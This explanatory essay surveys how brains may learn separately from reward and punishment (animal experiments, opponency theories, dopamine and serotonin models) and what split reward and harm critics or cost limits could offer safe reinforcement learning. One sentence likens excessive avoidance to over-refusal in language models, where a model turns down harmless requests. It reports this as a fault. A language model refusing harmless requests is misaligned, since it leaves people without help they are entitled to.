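# Separate reward and punishment learning in brains as a model for safe AI

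## Learning from reward and learning from punishment

Animals' brains seem to use partly separate systems to learn what to approach and what to avoid. The appetitive system learns about rewards and drives approach, while the aversive system learns about punishments and threats and drives avoidance or stopping. The two often push behaviour in opposite directions, which researchers call opponency. Some AI researchers have similarly built agents with one component that predicts reward and another that predicts harm or cost, partly in the hope of making the agents safer.

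Such a design has to handle situations like that of a rat that must cross a painful patch of floor to reach food. In *Conflict Test Battery for Studying the Act of Facing Threats*, Illescas-Huerta, Ramirez-Lugo and colleagues (2021) trained hungry rats for thirty days in an alley one metre long. Each end had a short stretch of safe floor, with 60 centimetres of steel bars in between that could deliver a shock. A light at the far end meant that a lever there would release a sugar pellet, and white noise meant that the bars might shock. By the last day, the rats took an average of 22.7 seconds to cross and press the lever with the light alone, and 81.6 seconds with both the light and the noise.

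There are at least two ways to build a creature that behaves like this. One design keeps a single score for crossing. If the pellet is worth 10 and the shock is worth −8, crossing scores 2. The other design stores the two values separately and compares them only when the creature has to act. A single score takes less memory and is enough for many purposes, but it loses information. Crossing for a crumb worth 3 at the risk of a sting worth −1 also scores 2, so a creature that stores only the total can't tell the dangerous crossing from the trivial one.

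The experimenters gave some of the same rats a low dose of diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, and ran the test with the shocks turned off. With the noise on, the drugged rats crossed in 23.3 seconds, compared with 62.6 seconds for rats given only salt water. With the light alone, the two groups hardly differed. In separate tests, the drugged rats froze at the noise about as much as the others did, and pressed the lever for food about as often. So the drug changed how the animals weighed food against danger without measurably changing what they remembered of either. This is some evidence against a theory in which the brain stores only the total, but it falls well short of showing that two distinct learning systems formed the two memories.

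### Learning with a critic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent is in some state (such as at the edge of the grid), takes an action (such as stepping forward or turning back) and receives a number called the reward. In the standard treatment, punishment is a negative reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

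Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a pellet worth 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. The value of a state, written V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy.

An agent rarely knows these values at the start, so it has to estimate them. The part that does the estimating is the critic, and the part that chooses actions is the actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the pairing to work by Barto and colleagues in 1983, who used it to balance a pole. The critic learns from prediction errors, that is, from differences between the outcome received and the outcome expected. In its most widely used form this is the temporal-difference error:

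δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it picked up on the way. The first two terms make up a fresh estimate of what s was worth, and the last is the old estimate. The critic then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the fresh one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a rat stands at the edge of the grid, a state its critic values at 2. It steps onto the bars and gets a shock worth −1, but it is now close to the food, in a state the critic values at 5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the error δ is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, and the value of the edge rises from 2 to 2.15. The actor uses the same error, and a positive δ makes the action just taken more likely next time. Both updates can happen before the rat gets the pellet, because the critic's estimate of the next state stands in for the rewards still to come.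 Over many trials, the value of the food spreads backwards along the path to it.

In this example, the rat received a shock and its estimate rose to 2.15. The increase is correct, given the food, but the new estimate does not show that the step was painful.

The same rat could instead have separate critics for reward and harm. Suppose the reward critic values the edge at 2.5 and the grid at 5, while the harm critic estimates 0.5 units of harm from the edge and none after the first shock. The reward error is 0 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, so the reward estimate rises to 2.7. The harm error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the harm estimate rises to 0.55. The rat now expects both more food and more pain than before, and the two estimates are stored separately.

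But subtracting one estimate from the other gives 2.15, the same as with the single critic. If both critics learn at the same rate and discount the future equally, and the actor receives only the difference, then splitting them does not change the agent's behaviour. Any gain in safety has to come from treating the two estimates differently. For example, the agent might learn about harm faster than about reward, or reject any action with a high harm estimate, whatever the reward.

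The field settled on one number for both reward and punishment partly for convenience, and partly because of what Murphy and others call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, is more sceptical. On this view, models that combine gains and losses into one learning signal may miss a difference in kind between them, especially when the loss is a threat to the body, because no later reward makes up for a mistake that kills or cripples the learner.

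### Reflexes that prediction sets off

The actor described so far learns which actions to take from their consequences, which is called instrumental learning. Animals also have Pavlovian responses, which are reactions to predicted reward or punishment that occur whether or not they help. A cue that predicts food draws the animal towards it, while one that predicts punishment tends to suppress action. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* gives the example of someone who freezes at the sound of a car horn.

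*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes Hershberger's experiment with hungry chicks. When a chick ran towards its food bowl, the bowl retreated at twice the chick's speed, and when the chick ran away, the bowl followed, again at twice the chick's speed. The chick therefore had to run away from the food to eat. An agent that learned purely from consequences would find this no harder than the ordinary arrangement, but a chick has to overcome a built-in tendency to approach food.

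In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour attribute the persistence of this handicap to a drawback of flexible learning. An instrumental learner can in principle come to perform any action it is able to try, but it has to learn by trial and error, which is dangerous when errors lead to shocks or predators. Pavlovian responses are innate, so the animal doesn't have to learn what to do. Mahajan accordingly treats withdrawal from predicted harm as a safety layer that lets the animal react before the damage happens, though it misses some reward that a bolder animal would have collected.

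Instrumental and Pavlovian control are hard to separate in practice. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) observe that virtually all conditioning situations involve both, and that an act such as walking can be under either kind of control. The rat in the alley has learned to cross and press a lever because doing so yields food, which is instrumental. The noise also makes it freeze, a Pavlovian response that does nothing to turn off the shock. Its long delay before crossing is behavioural inhibition, the slowing or stopping of action under threat or conflict, and could be instrumental, Pavlovian or both. *Pavlovian impatience* uses the term "Pavlovian bias" for the influence of Pavlovian reactions on instrumental choice.

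The split critics in the worked example make predictions, which an actor uses to choose actions, but they have no reflexes. An engineer who wants to copy the aversive system therefore has to decide whether to copy its separate predictions, its reflexes or both. This choice greatly affects what the agent will do before it has learned anything.

### Where the brain does this

Dopamine is a chemical messenger released by neurons in the midbrain. Bursts of it come when events turn out better than expected, much like the temporal-difference error. Much of it goes to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. The lower part of the striatum is the nucleus accumbens. Serotonin is another messenger, and much of the forebrain's supply comes from the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Theorists have linked serotonin to punishment and to holding back,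 and in one influential model, based on the average rate of reward, it acts as dopamine's opponent. The amygdala, a small almond-shaped structure on each side of the brain, learns which cues signal a threat and organises the defensive response.

Recordings from these areas give reasons to doubt that the brain has a reward critic in one place and a harm critic in another.

### Putting a limit on harm

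AI researchers arrived at separate scores for reward and harm mostly by a different route, through engineering. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. The designer gives the agent a cost signal alongside the reward signal, and sets a ceiling on the cost. Constrained reinforcement learning is training that maximises reward while keeping expected cost below that ceiling:

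maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b

J(π) is the expected discounted reward under policy π, C(π) is the expected discounted cost, and b is the limit on that cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Many methods estimate C with a cost critic, which learns like an ordinary critic but from costs rather than rewards.

A limit on shocks works differently from a simple penalty when the reward changes. If the designer subtracts a fixed amount of reward per shock, good enough food will justify any number of shocks. Suppose the designer instead counts each shock as one unit and sets the limit b at 0.1 per crossing (ignoring the discount). The agent may then take an average of one shock in ten crossings, however good the food is. Because the limit applies to an average, the agent may still take several shocks in one crossing if enough crossings without shocks offset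 them.

The cost limit b is difficult to set. Gu and colleagues warn that an agent with a loose cost function may not be safe while it learns. If the limit is zero or below, the agent may earn very little reward. A designer chooses the limit for the machine, but nobody gives a rat a limit on how many shocks to accept per food pellet.

### Three claims

Using the brain as a model for safe AI involves three claims: that brains learn from reward and punishment separately, that this separation provides safety, and that it causes characteristic faults in both brains and machines. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

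Neural recordings provide mixed evidence on whether brains keep reward and punishment separate. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, let rats forage near a robotic predator. Neurons in the basolateral amygdala responded mostly to the predator, while neurons in the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain, carried information about both the threat and the value of the food. Dopamine isn't specific to reward either. Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, review evidence that it also rises when an animal successfully avoids something bad, much as it does for an unexpected treat. They add that researchers have mostly studied threat, avoidance and reward "in silos", so what looks like a clean split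 in the brain may partly reflect how the research was divided.

A recent experiment suggests that separate memories of reward and punishment aren't enough for safety. *Top-down corticostriatal control of adaptive restraint during motivational conflict* (Illescas-Huerta, Hernández-Ortiz and Sotres-Bayon, 2026) reports what happened when the prelimbic cortex was temporarily silenced in eight rats during the grid-crossing task. Other rats given the same treatment still froze at a threatening tone and still worked for food, so both memories had survived. But on trials that combined the food cue with the danger cue, the eight rats behaved just as they did without the danger cue, making no use of the knowledge that should have slowed them down. An artificial agent with an excellent cost critic could fail in the same way if its actor gave the critic's output too little weight. A fair test in machines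 would compare split critics, such as those of the MaxPain algorithm, with a single critic on the same task, and measure both the harm suffered and the reward earned.

The fault that most concerns researchers is excessive avoidance, where the lost reward outweighs the harm prevented. Its nearest counterpart in language models is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Miyagami, Honshuku and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Evaluation of behavioural selection processes in conflict scenarios*. Ten mice had to walk from a start box across a flat floor and then a grid to reach sugar water, and the experimenters raised the shock on the grid step by step until each mouse gave up. Six of the ten gave up at 0.8 milliamps. As the shocks grew stronger, the mice turned back more often on the grid. At the level where they gave up, they also began turning back on the flat floor,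 where they had never received a shock.

Giving up on sugar water at that point may be sensible. Retreating from a floor that has never hurt is harder to justify, and Miyagami and colleagues compare it to the spread of fear in anxiety disorders. But a separate aversive system may not be the cause. Temporal-difference learning passes both good and bad values backwards from each state to the one before it, so a learner with a single critic would also learn to avoid the floor that leads to the grid. To show that the split causes excessive avoidance, someone would have to find more of it in agents with two critics than in comparable agents with one.

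## Theories of two opposed systems in the brain

A single critic can also spread avoidance to a safe floor, so a theory with two systems has to explain what the second one adds. Theorists since the 1960s have given different answers. Some separate learning about reward from learning about punishment. Others keep one prediction error and divide it between two chemical messengers. Still others separate acting from holding still, regardless of why the animal does either.

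### Konorski's two systems

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that when a cue predicts food, the animal links the cue both to the sensory details of the food, which produce specific responses such as chewing, and to a general appetitive system, which all rewards share and which produces approach. Shocks, loud noises and illness similarly share one aversive system, which produces withdrawal, and the two systems inhibit each other.

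Evidence that different punishments share a system comes from an effect called blocking. An animal that already knows that a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the shock no longer surprises it. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2022) describes a 1974 experiment in which one cue first predicted a shock, and then that cue and a new one together predicted a startling noise. The old cue still blocked learning about the new one, as if the animals had learned to expect something bad, without much regard to what it was.

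Mutual inhibition also implies that a cue signaling the absence of shock should act much like a cue for food. The 2022 experiments tested this by giving rats a cue five seconds after each shock, so that it came to signal safety. The experimenters then presented the safety cue together with a new cue, followed by a food pellet. The rats learned less about this new cue than about one presented with a neutral cue, and they learned more about one presented with a cue for shock. Each group had only eight rats, but the reduced learning with the safety cue, known as blocking, matches what Dickinson and Dearing found in 1979 in *Appetitive—aversive interactions inhibitory processes*.

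Both results also follow from a single scale that runs from bad to good. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the safety cue has a value of 0.4. The food produces a prediction error of only 0.6, so the rat learns less about the new cue. If a shock cue with a value of −0.4 replaces the safety cue, the error is 1.4 and the rat learns more. A single scale can also explain the result in the title of *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction*, since a shock is a worse surprise for an animal that expects food. These experiments are good evidence that reward and punishment oppose each other, but they don't show that the brain learns about them separately.

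### Feelings that set off their opposites

Konorski's theory explained less about what happens when a pleasure or pain goes on for a while and then stops. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, describe dogs that received ten-second shocks in a harness. During the first few shocks, some dogs' hearts sped up by 150 beats a minute. When the shock ended, the rate quickly fell below normal, often by 20 to 30 beats, and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions the shock hardly raised the heart rate, but the fall afterwards had grown to more than 50 beats in some dogs, and recovery took two to five minutes. The dogs crept about warily after early sessions, but after later ones they raced around, jumped up at people and wagged their tails.

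Solomon and Corbit explain this with two processes. The shock sets off a fast, unpleasant *a* process, which then sets off a slow *b* process with the opposite feeling. The dog feels the difference between the two at any moment. With repeated shocks, the *b* process grows stronger while the *a* process stays about the same.

If *a* has a strength of 100 for as long as the shock lasts, and *b* climbs to 30 in a dog new to the experiment, the dog's distress starts at 100 and falls to 70. When the shock stops, *a* vanishes at once, leaving 30 units of relief that slowly fade. In an experienced dog, *b* might climb to 90, so the distress falls to 10 and the relief afterwards starts at 90.

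The theory treats pleasures in the same way. Regular opiate users lose most of the initial rush, while their withdrawal gets worse and lasts longer. *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) reports a small, unfinished experiment in which Solomon let sleeping babies, about twelve hours old, suck on a bottle for a minute and then took it away. They began crying within five to ten seconds and continued for several minutes, although babies that age usually aren't hungry.

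This opponency differs from Konorski's because the *b* process is a reaction to the *a* process and can strengthen without the animal learning that one event predicts another. The rebound may not need a separate process that builds up. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) points to an alternative from Stephen Grossberg, in which the system that responds to the stimulus gradually adapts to it, so its activity drops below the opposing system's when the stimulus stops.

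### A system for conflict

The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray, later joined by Neil McNaughton, argued for three systems. One pursues rewards. Another handles fight, flight and freezing in response to threats that the animal only needs to escape. The third, the behavioural inhibition system, takes over when the animal has reasons both to approach and to stay away.

In Gray's early version, this system responded to cues for punishment, cues that an expected reward wouldn't come, and novelty. In Gray and McNaughton's 2000 revision, it responds instead to conflict between goals, most often between approach and avoidance. When the system detects a conflict, it halts what the animal was doing, raises arousal and turns attention to the possible danger. A rat in this state stretches forward, sniffs and scans its surroundings. The system also gives bad outcomes more weight until the conflict is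 resolved, which makes a cautious choice more likely.

The revision separates fear from anxiety by whether the animal needs to move away from danger or towards it. A rat is afraid when it runs from a cat and anxious when it has to search for food where a cat might be. Gray and McNaughton based this distinction heavily on evidence that common anti-anxiety drugs reduce the cautious behaviour but have much less effect on flight. Diazepam fits this pattern, since it reduced the hesitation of the rats in the alley but hardly affected their freezing.

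If Gray and McNaughton are right, the brain has a reason to keep the reward and punishment values separate for longer than Konorski's theory requires. The pellet with the shock and the crumb with the sting have the same total value, but the pellet involves far more conflict. A system that received only the totals could not slow down more for the pellet than for the crumb.

### Serotonin and defence

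Bill Deakin, a British psychiatrist, and Frederico Graeff, a Brazilian pharmacologist, proposed a chemical basis for the aversive system. As Daw and colleagues summarise their account, dopamine promotes approach, while serotonin from the dorsal raphe opposes it and promotes avoidance. The balance between dopamine and serotonin in the lower part of the striatum determines whether the animal approaches or avoids.

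Deakin and Graeff proposed that serotonin increases caution about threats that are still some way off, but that when a threat is very close, it restrains the periaqueductal grey, a part of the brainstem that triggers fight and flight. More serotonin would then make an animal warier of a distant predator but less likely to panic at a near one.

Philippe Soubrié had argued in 1986 for a simpler view, that serotonin supports behavioural inhibition in general. Daw and colleagues note that the two views are hard to tell apart because most experiments on behavioural inhibition involve punishment. In a typical experiment, a rat presses a lever for food and has to stop when a signal indicates that pressing will also bring a shock. If a drug that lowers serotonin makes the rat keep pressing, the drug could have weakened either the rat's expectation of the shock or its ability to stop.

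The chemical evidence for opponency is also lopsided, as Daw and colleagues found much more evidence that serotonin restrains dopamine than the reverse. In some experiments, extra serotonin in the nucleus accumbens even raised dopamine there.

### One prediction error, two messengers

Daw and colleagues wanted to derive opponency from the mathematics of learning. Their starting point was a gap in the standard theory of dopamine, which treated life as a series of separate trials. An animal's rewards usually continue without a clear end, so their sum can grow for ever. One remedy is the discount factor. Another is to subtract from each reward the average reward per step, written r̄, and to measure how much better or worse than average things will be:

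V(s) = the expected sum of (r − r̄) from s onwards

The prediction error then has one more term than before:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

The learner estimates r̄ with a running average, which moves a small fraction η of the way towards each new reward:

r̄ ← r̄ + η(r − r̄)

Suppose a rat gets unsignaled food pellets worth 1 at random, about one every five seconds, so V stays the same from one second to the next. At first the running average r̄ is 0, and a pellet produces an error of 1. With experience, r̄ rises to 0.2 per second. A pellet then produces an error of 0.8, each second without one produces −0.2, and the errors cancel out over time. If the pellets stop, the error is −0.2 per second at first and shrinks as r̄ falls back toward 0, which takes several minutes with η at 0.01. This reproduces the pattern Solomon and Corbit described, with a strong first reaction, a weaker one with experience,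 and a slow rebound when the stimulus ends, without any special assumptions about feelings.

Brief bursts of dopamine (phasic activity) already seemed to match the fast-changing part of the error, r + V(s′) − V(s). The remaining term, −r̄, changes slowly and acts in the opposite direction. Daw and colleagues suggested that the slow background level of serotonin (tonic activity), acting in opposition to dopamine, carries this term. Serotonin, which Deakin and Graeff had tied to threat, would then rise in a place full of food, because it would track the average reward against which each new reward is compared.

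Punishment adds two more terms. If a is the punishment at each step and ā is its running average, then

δ = r − r̄ − a + ā + V(s′) − V(s)

The average punishment, ā, has a plus sign because in a place with constant shocks, a second without one is better than usual. Daw and colleagues therefore assigned ā to tonic dopamine, which is as surprising as their claim about serotonin. They also drew on microdialysis experiments, in which researchers sampled the fluid around neurons through fine probes and found that dopamine rose when animals received shocks. Dopamine should not rise in response to shocks if it tracks only reward.

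They also proposed that brief bursts of serotonin carry a prediction error for future punishment, as dopamine's bursts do for reward, but they called this speculative. Microdialysis is too slow to detect such bursts, and recordings from serotonin neurons had given only a few hints of them.

### Why neurons might need two channels

Dopamine neurons can represent bad news by firing below their resting rate, but that rate is only a few spikes a second, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. In 2002, Daw and colleagues also knew of no evidence that other brain areas could detect pauses in firing. Using two channels avoids these problems because one can increase its firing for good news and the other for bad.

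In the simplest version, dopamine carries the positive part of the fast error, serotonin carries the negative part, and subtracting one from the other recovers the whole. But dopamine neurons do pause when an expected reward fails to arrive. Daw and colleagues therefore let each channel carry a little of the opposite signal as well. With δp for the fast part of the error, [δp]⁺ for its size when positive, [δp]⁻ for its size when negative, and m for the degree of separation,

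dopamine = m[δp]⁺ − (1 − m)[δp]⁻ + ā

serotonin = m[δp]⁻ − (1 − m)[δp]⁺ + r̄

Suppose m is 0.8, the averages are zero and a reward worth 1 fails to arrive, so that δp is −1. Dopamine then falls by 0.2 and serotonin rises by 0.8. The change in dopamine minus the change in serotonin is −1, which equals δp.

Boureau and Dayan (2010) point out in *Opponency Revisited* that only the difference between the two channels has to represent net value, so their sum can represent something else. Activities of 10 and 8 have a difference of 2 and a sum of 18, while activities of 3 and 1 have the same difference but a sum of 4. The sum could measure how much is at stake, which is roughly what a conflict detector needs. The firing-rate argument, however, gives an engineer no reason to use separate channels, because a computer can store a negative number.

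The equations in the 2002 model do not separate learning about reward from learning about punishment. They describe one error that happens to travel through two chemicals. Only in their discussion do Daw and colleagues suggest splitting the value estimate itself:

V(s) = V⁺(s) − V⁻(s)

Each part would learn mostly from its own channel, so this is a version of split critics. It accounts for some facts that are hard to explain with a single value. Suppose a tone predicts food and has V⁺ at 5 and V⁻ at 0. When the food stops, the animal stops responding to the tone. A single critic does this by reducing the tone's value to 0, which erases the old learning. A split critic could instead raise V⁻ to 5 and leave V⁺ alone. If V⁻ later fades to 2, the tone's net value rises to 3 and the response returns without new training, as has been observed in animals.

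Daw and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their theory. Some recordings showed dopamine neurons mostly firing faster during punishment, while others showed them mostly firing slower. In one experiment, dopamine neurons stayed quiet when the model required a positive error, and the researchers had to make an adjustment they called ad hoc to fit that result. They also did not explain Pavlovian reactions like the one that hampered Hershberger's chicks.

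### Swapping the slow signals

Eight years later, Daw, one of the same theorists, reversed the claim about slow signals with Cools and Nakamura. *Serotonin and Dopamine* (Cools, Nakamura and Daw, 2010) proposes that tonic dopamine tracks average reward and tonic serotonin tracks average punishment. It builds on 2007 work by Yael Niv and colleagues on how fast an animal should act.

Acting quickly takes more energy, but acting slowly delays every later reward. In a simple version of the model, a rat that takes τ seconds to press a lever pays an energy cost of c/τ. It also loses r̄τ in rewards that it could have earned in that time, which Niv and colleagues call the opportunity cost of time. The total is smallest when

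τ = √(c / r̄)

If c is 20 and the average reward is 0.2 per second, the best time is 10 seconds. If the average reward rises to 0.8 per second, the best time falls to 5 seconds. An animal in a rich environment should therefore move faster, and a slow dopamine signal that tracked average reward would explain why dopamine is involved in both reward and vigour.

Cools and colleagues extend the argument to punishment. If pressing the lever also brings shocks, the rat loses less by waiting, so they subtract the average punishment from the average reward. With an average reward of 0.2 and an average punishment of 0.15, the difference is 0.05 and the best time is 20 seconds. The link between serotonin, punishment and behavioural inhibition then has the same explanation as the link between dopamine, reward and vigour.

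The same net average should affect other choices. Suppose a rat can take one pellet now or three in ten seconds. If the average outcome is worth 0.1 pellets per second, waiting forgoes 1 pellet, which leaves the larger reward worth 2, so the rat should wait. At 0.3 per second, waiting forgoes 3, so the rat should take the single pellet. A better average should also make animals quicker to abandon an action that brings only moderate reward. And if they judge wins and losses against the average, a higher average will make a modest but certain win seem like a loss, which tends to make people and other animals gamble.

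Kenji Doya proposed a rival theory in which serotonin sets the discount factor γ. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) reviews supporting experiments in which animals and people with less serotonin became less willing to wait for larger rewards. Cools and colleagues treat Doya's idea as, in effect, a special case of theirs, since low serotonin would make waiting seem more unpleasant. The two theories are therefore hard to tell apart with experiments on patience alone.

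Boureau and Dayan also abandon the 2002 assignment, and they explain what was wrong with the reasons for it. Learning requires subtracting average reward, but neurons could do this by adapting to a steady input, without an opposing chemical. The rise in dopamine during shocks also has another explanation, if it happens mainly when the animal might be able to escape.

Cools and colleagues limit their theory to punishments that the animal's actions bring about, for which doing less is the right response. The theory doesn't cover a shock that will arrive unless the animal moves, and they suggest that separate mechanisms handle such cases. Recordings don't settle even the main claim. In monkeys, some dorsal raphe neurons fire more for small rewards than for large ones, as a punishment signal might, but others do the reverse, and nobody could tell which of them released serotonin.

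### Good or bad, go or stop

Boureau and Dayan think that earlier theories put too much weight on whether an outcome is good or bad. They add a second axis, from vigorous action to inhibition. The two axes are independent in principle, so a rat can face any of four situations: it may have to press a lever to get food, keep still to get food, run to escape a shock, or stay off a grid to avoid a shock.

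Animals find the first two much easier to learn than the last two. Boureau and Dayan attribute this to the brain's evolved assumptions that food rarely comes to an animal that does nothing and that many dangers come from going to the wrong place. Pavlovian responses reflect these assumptions, so they help animals learn the first two but interfere with learning the last two.

Animals do learn to run from shocks, though, and they need dopamine to do it. Boureau and Dayan explain this by letting the zero point on the reward axis move. If a rat expects a shock worth −8, then getting no shock is 8 better than expected. Safety then acts as a reward, an idea from the two-factor theory of avoidance, and dopamine can drive escape much as it drives approach to food. The shock and the escape together must still count as bad, or the rat would seek out shocks for the relief. Solomon and Corbit's parachutists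 come close to this, since they jump partly for the elation that follows the fear.

Some drug experiments fit this account. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs fail to learn to escape when a cue warns of a shock. But when experimenters later test them without the drug or any more shocks, the rats slowly begin to escape. Apparently, they had learned that the cue was bad even while dopamine was blocked, and had only failed to act on it.

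There is less support for the idea that serotonin is a general teaching signal for punishment. Mice genetically engineered to lack brain serotonin are better than normal mice at learning to fear a place where they received shocks. Boureau and Dayan conclude that serotonin's clearest role is in inhibition, and leave open how much it has to do with punishment itself. If the aversive system has a critic, serotonin may not be its main messenger.

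### Opponency within dopamine

Changes in dopamine alone can either promote or suppress action, because the cells that receive it in the striatum come in two main types. Cells with D1 receptors form the direct or "go" pathway, which promotes action. Cells with D2 receptors form the indirect or "no-go" pathway, which suppresses action. Dopamine excites the D1 cells and inhibits the D2 cells, so a rise in dopamine favours action through both pathways.

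D2 receptors respond to much lower concentrations of dopamine than D1 receptors do. In a theory developed by Michael Frank, bursts of dopamine mainly strengthen the go pathway, while dips release the D2 cells from inhibition and strengthen the no-go pathway. This may answer the worry that other brain areas can't detect a pause in dopamine, because a dip makes a different set of cells more active.

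The division is only approximate. Avery and Krichmar cite evidence that brief dopamine release also affects D2 cells directly. Boureau and Dayan doubt that the no-go pathway is a general mechanism for inhibiting action, because it is unclear how it would help an animal that has to wait to get a reward.

In 2014 Anne Collins and Frank turned the idea into a model called Opponent Actor Learning, or OpAL. It has a critic that computes a prediction error δ in the usual way. For each action, the actor has a go weight G and a no-go weight N, both of which start at 1:

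G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

The strength of an action is β₁G − β₂N, where β₁ and β₂ set how much each pathway counts. Each update to the weights G and N is proportional to the weight's current value, so larger weights change faster. If αδ stays between −1 and 1, neither G nor N can become negative.

If α is 0.2, and one action has led to five good surprises of 0.5 each while another has led to three, their go weights are now 1.61 and 1.33, a difference of 0.28. Their no-go weights are 0.59 and 0.73, which differ by half as much. The go pathway is therefore better at distinguishing good actions from each other. With bad surprises the go and no-go numbers swap, so the no-go pathway is better at distinguishing bad actions. Collins and Frank suggest that dopamine at the moment of choice raises β₁ and lowers β₂, so that an animal with more dopamine responds more to differences in benefit and less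 to differences in cost.

OpAL has two opposed actors but only one critic. If a shock and a missing pellet produce the same negative error, they strengthen the no-go weight by the same amount, and the model does not record which one happened. Good evidence for the go and no-go pathways would therefore support opponency in how animals choose, but it would not show whether they predict harm separately from reward.

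### Predictions that experiments can test

The dispute over slow signals should be the easiest to settle, because the two assignments are opposites. If an animal gets plenty of food and no punishment, the 2002 model predicts that background serotonin will rise, while Cools and colleagues' theory doesn't. During repeated shocks that the animal can't avoid, the 2002 model predicts a rise in background dopamine, but Boureau and Dayan expect one only when escape seems possible. In the results they review, dopamine rises during inescapable shock in the prefrontal cortex, which they find troubling, but not in the nucleus accumbens.

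Experimenters can test serotonin's role by lowering it and measuring behaviour in four conditions, which combine reward or punishment with acting or holding still. If its role is in punishment, behaviour should change in both punishment conditions. If its role is in inhibition, behaviour should change in both conditions that require holding still, including the one that offers only food. A change only when subjects must hold still to avoid punishment would favour the kind of link that Cools and colleagues propose. Researchers have since run such experiments in people, using diets that temporarily lower serotonin.

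A single critic gives a negative value to a cue that signals the absence of an expected reward. If the experimenter keeps presenting the cue alone, with nothing following it, that value should shrink towards zero. With split critics, the cue can have a positive and a negative prediction at once, and if the positive one fades first, the cue will become more strongly negative. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened, which is among the better reasons to take separate values seriously.

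OpAL's most distinctive prediction is that changing dopamine after an animal has finished learning will still change its choices, because dopamine sets the balance between two existing sets of weights. When dopamine is high, the animal should favour an option with a larger benefit and a larger drawback over a safe one. Experimenters can now use light to stimulate particular neurons and so change dopamine only at the moment of choice, which they cannot do with drugs that act for an hour.

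## Experiments on approach and avoidance in animals

Optogenetics is a method of controlling neurons with light. Experimenters give the chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shine light into the brain through a thin fibre, which switches the neurons on or off depending on the protein. They can also give cells a sensor that glows more brightly when it binds dopamine or serotonin. Many studies have used such tools on only one of these two chemicals, which is a poor way to test whether the two work against each other.

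### Dopamine rises and serotonin falls

Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford University engineered mice in which they could observe and control dopamine and serotonin neurons at the same time. The mice learned that a tone and a flashing light came before a sweet reward. Weiler reports in *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* that dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens jumped in response to the reward, while serotonin signaling fell.

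The experimenters then blunted these responses while the mice were learning. They inhibited the dopamine neurons when they would normally have fired more, and stimulated the serotonin neurons because their activity normally falls. Mice with both responses blunted did not learn to connect the cue with the reward.

Accounts differ on whether mice could learn when the experimenters blunted only one response. Weiler reports that these mice couldn't learn either. The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning* reports that they performed worse but still learned. The second account fits better with a later paper from the same laboratory, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* (Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes both responses as necessary for a stimulus to be "maximally reinforcing". If that is right,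 each chemical supplies part of one teaching signal, much as in the 2002 model.

In another test, mice could choose between corners where light raised dopamine in the core of the accumbens, lowered serotonin there, or did both. They preferred the corner where it did both. Cardozo Pinto told Weiler that anyone walking into the room could see the result, because all the mice were on that side of the box.

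In a control experiment, mice with both responses blunted also drank less sugar water, so they may have learned less because they enjoyed the sugar less. Cardozo Pinto favours this explanation, in which the two chemicals affect how pleasant a reward is and therefore how well it reinforces behaviour.

All of these experiments used rewards, so they don't show that serotonin teaches animals about punishment. A fall in serotonin might help reward learning because serotonin normally signals harm, because it holds behaviour back, or because it dampens the response to anything pleasant. To test the first explanation, experimenters would have to block the serotonin response to a shock and see whether the animal still learned to avoid the shock.

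Malenka doesn't expect the result to hold everywhere in the brain, and points out that in other settings a rise in serotonin in the accumbens makes mice more sociable. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist at Princeton, bases her doubts on the lateral habenula, a small region that restrains dopamine neurons. Serotonin prevents bursts of firing there, so its release should increase dopamine activity. Peter Dayan, one of the theorists behind the 2002 model, is somewhat more optimistic. The experimenters found that serotonin and dopamine oppose each other in both the core and the medial shell of the accumbens, which differ in other ways. When something unpleasant happens, dopamine falls in most of the accumbens but rises in parts of the medial shell. Nobody has yet tested whether serotonin opposes dopamine in those parts during unpleasant events.

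### Where the two signals meet

In their 2026 study, Cardozo Pinto and colleagues investigated how the chemicals could have opposite effects on behaviour by mapping serotonin receptors on the striatum's go (D1) and no-go (D2) cells. Mice have fourteen genes for serotonin receptors, and these cells widely use seven of them. Two excitatory types, 2A and 2C, were more common on the no-go cells.

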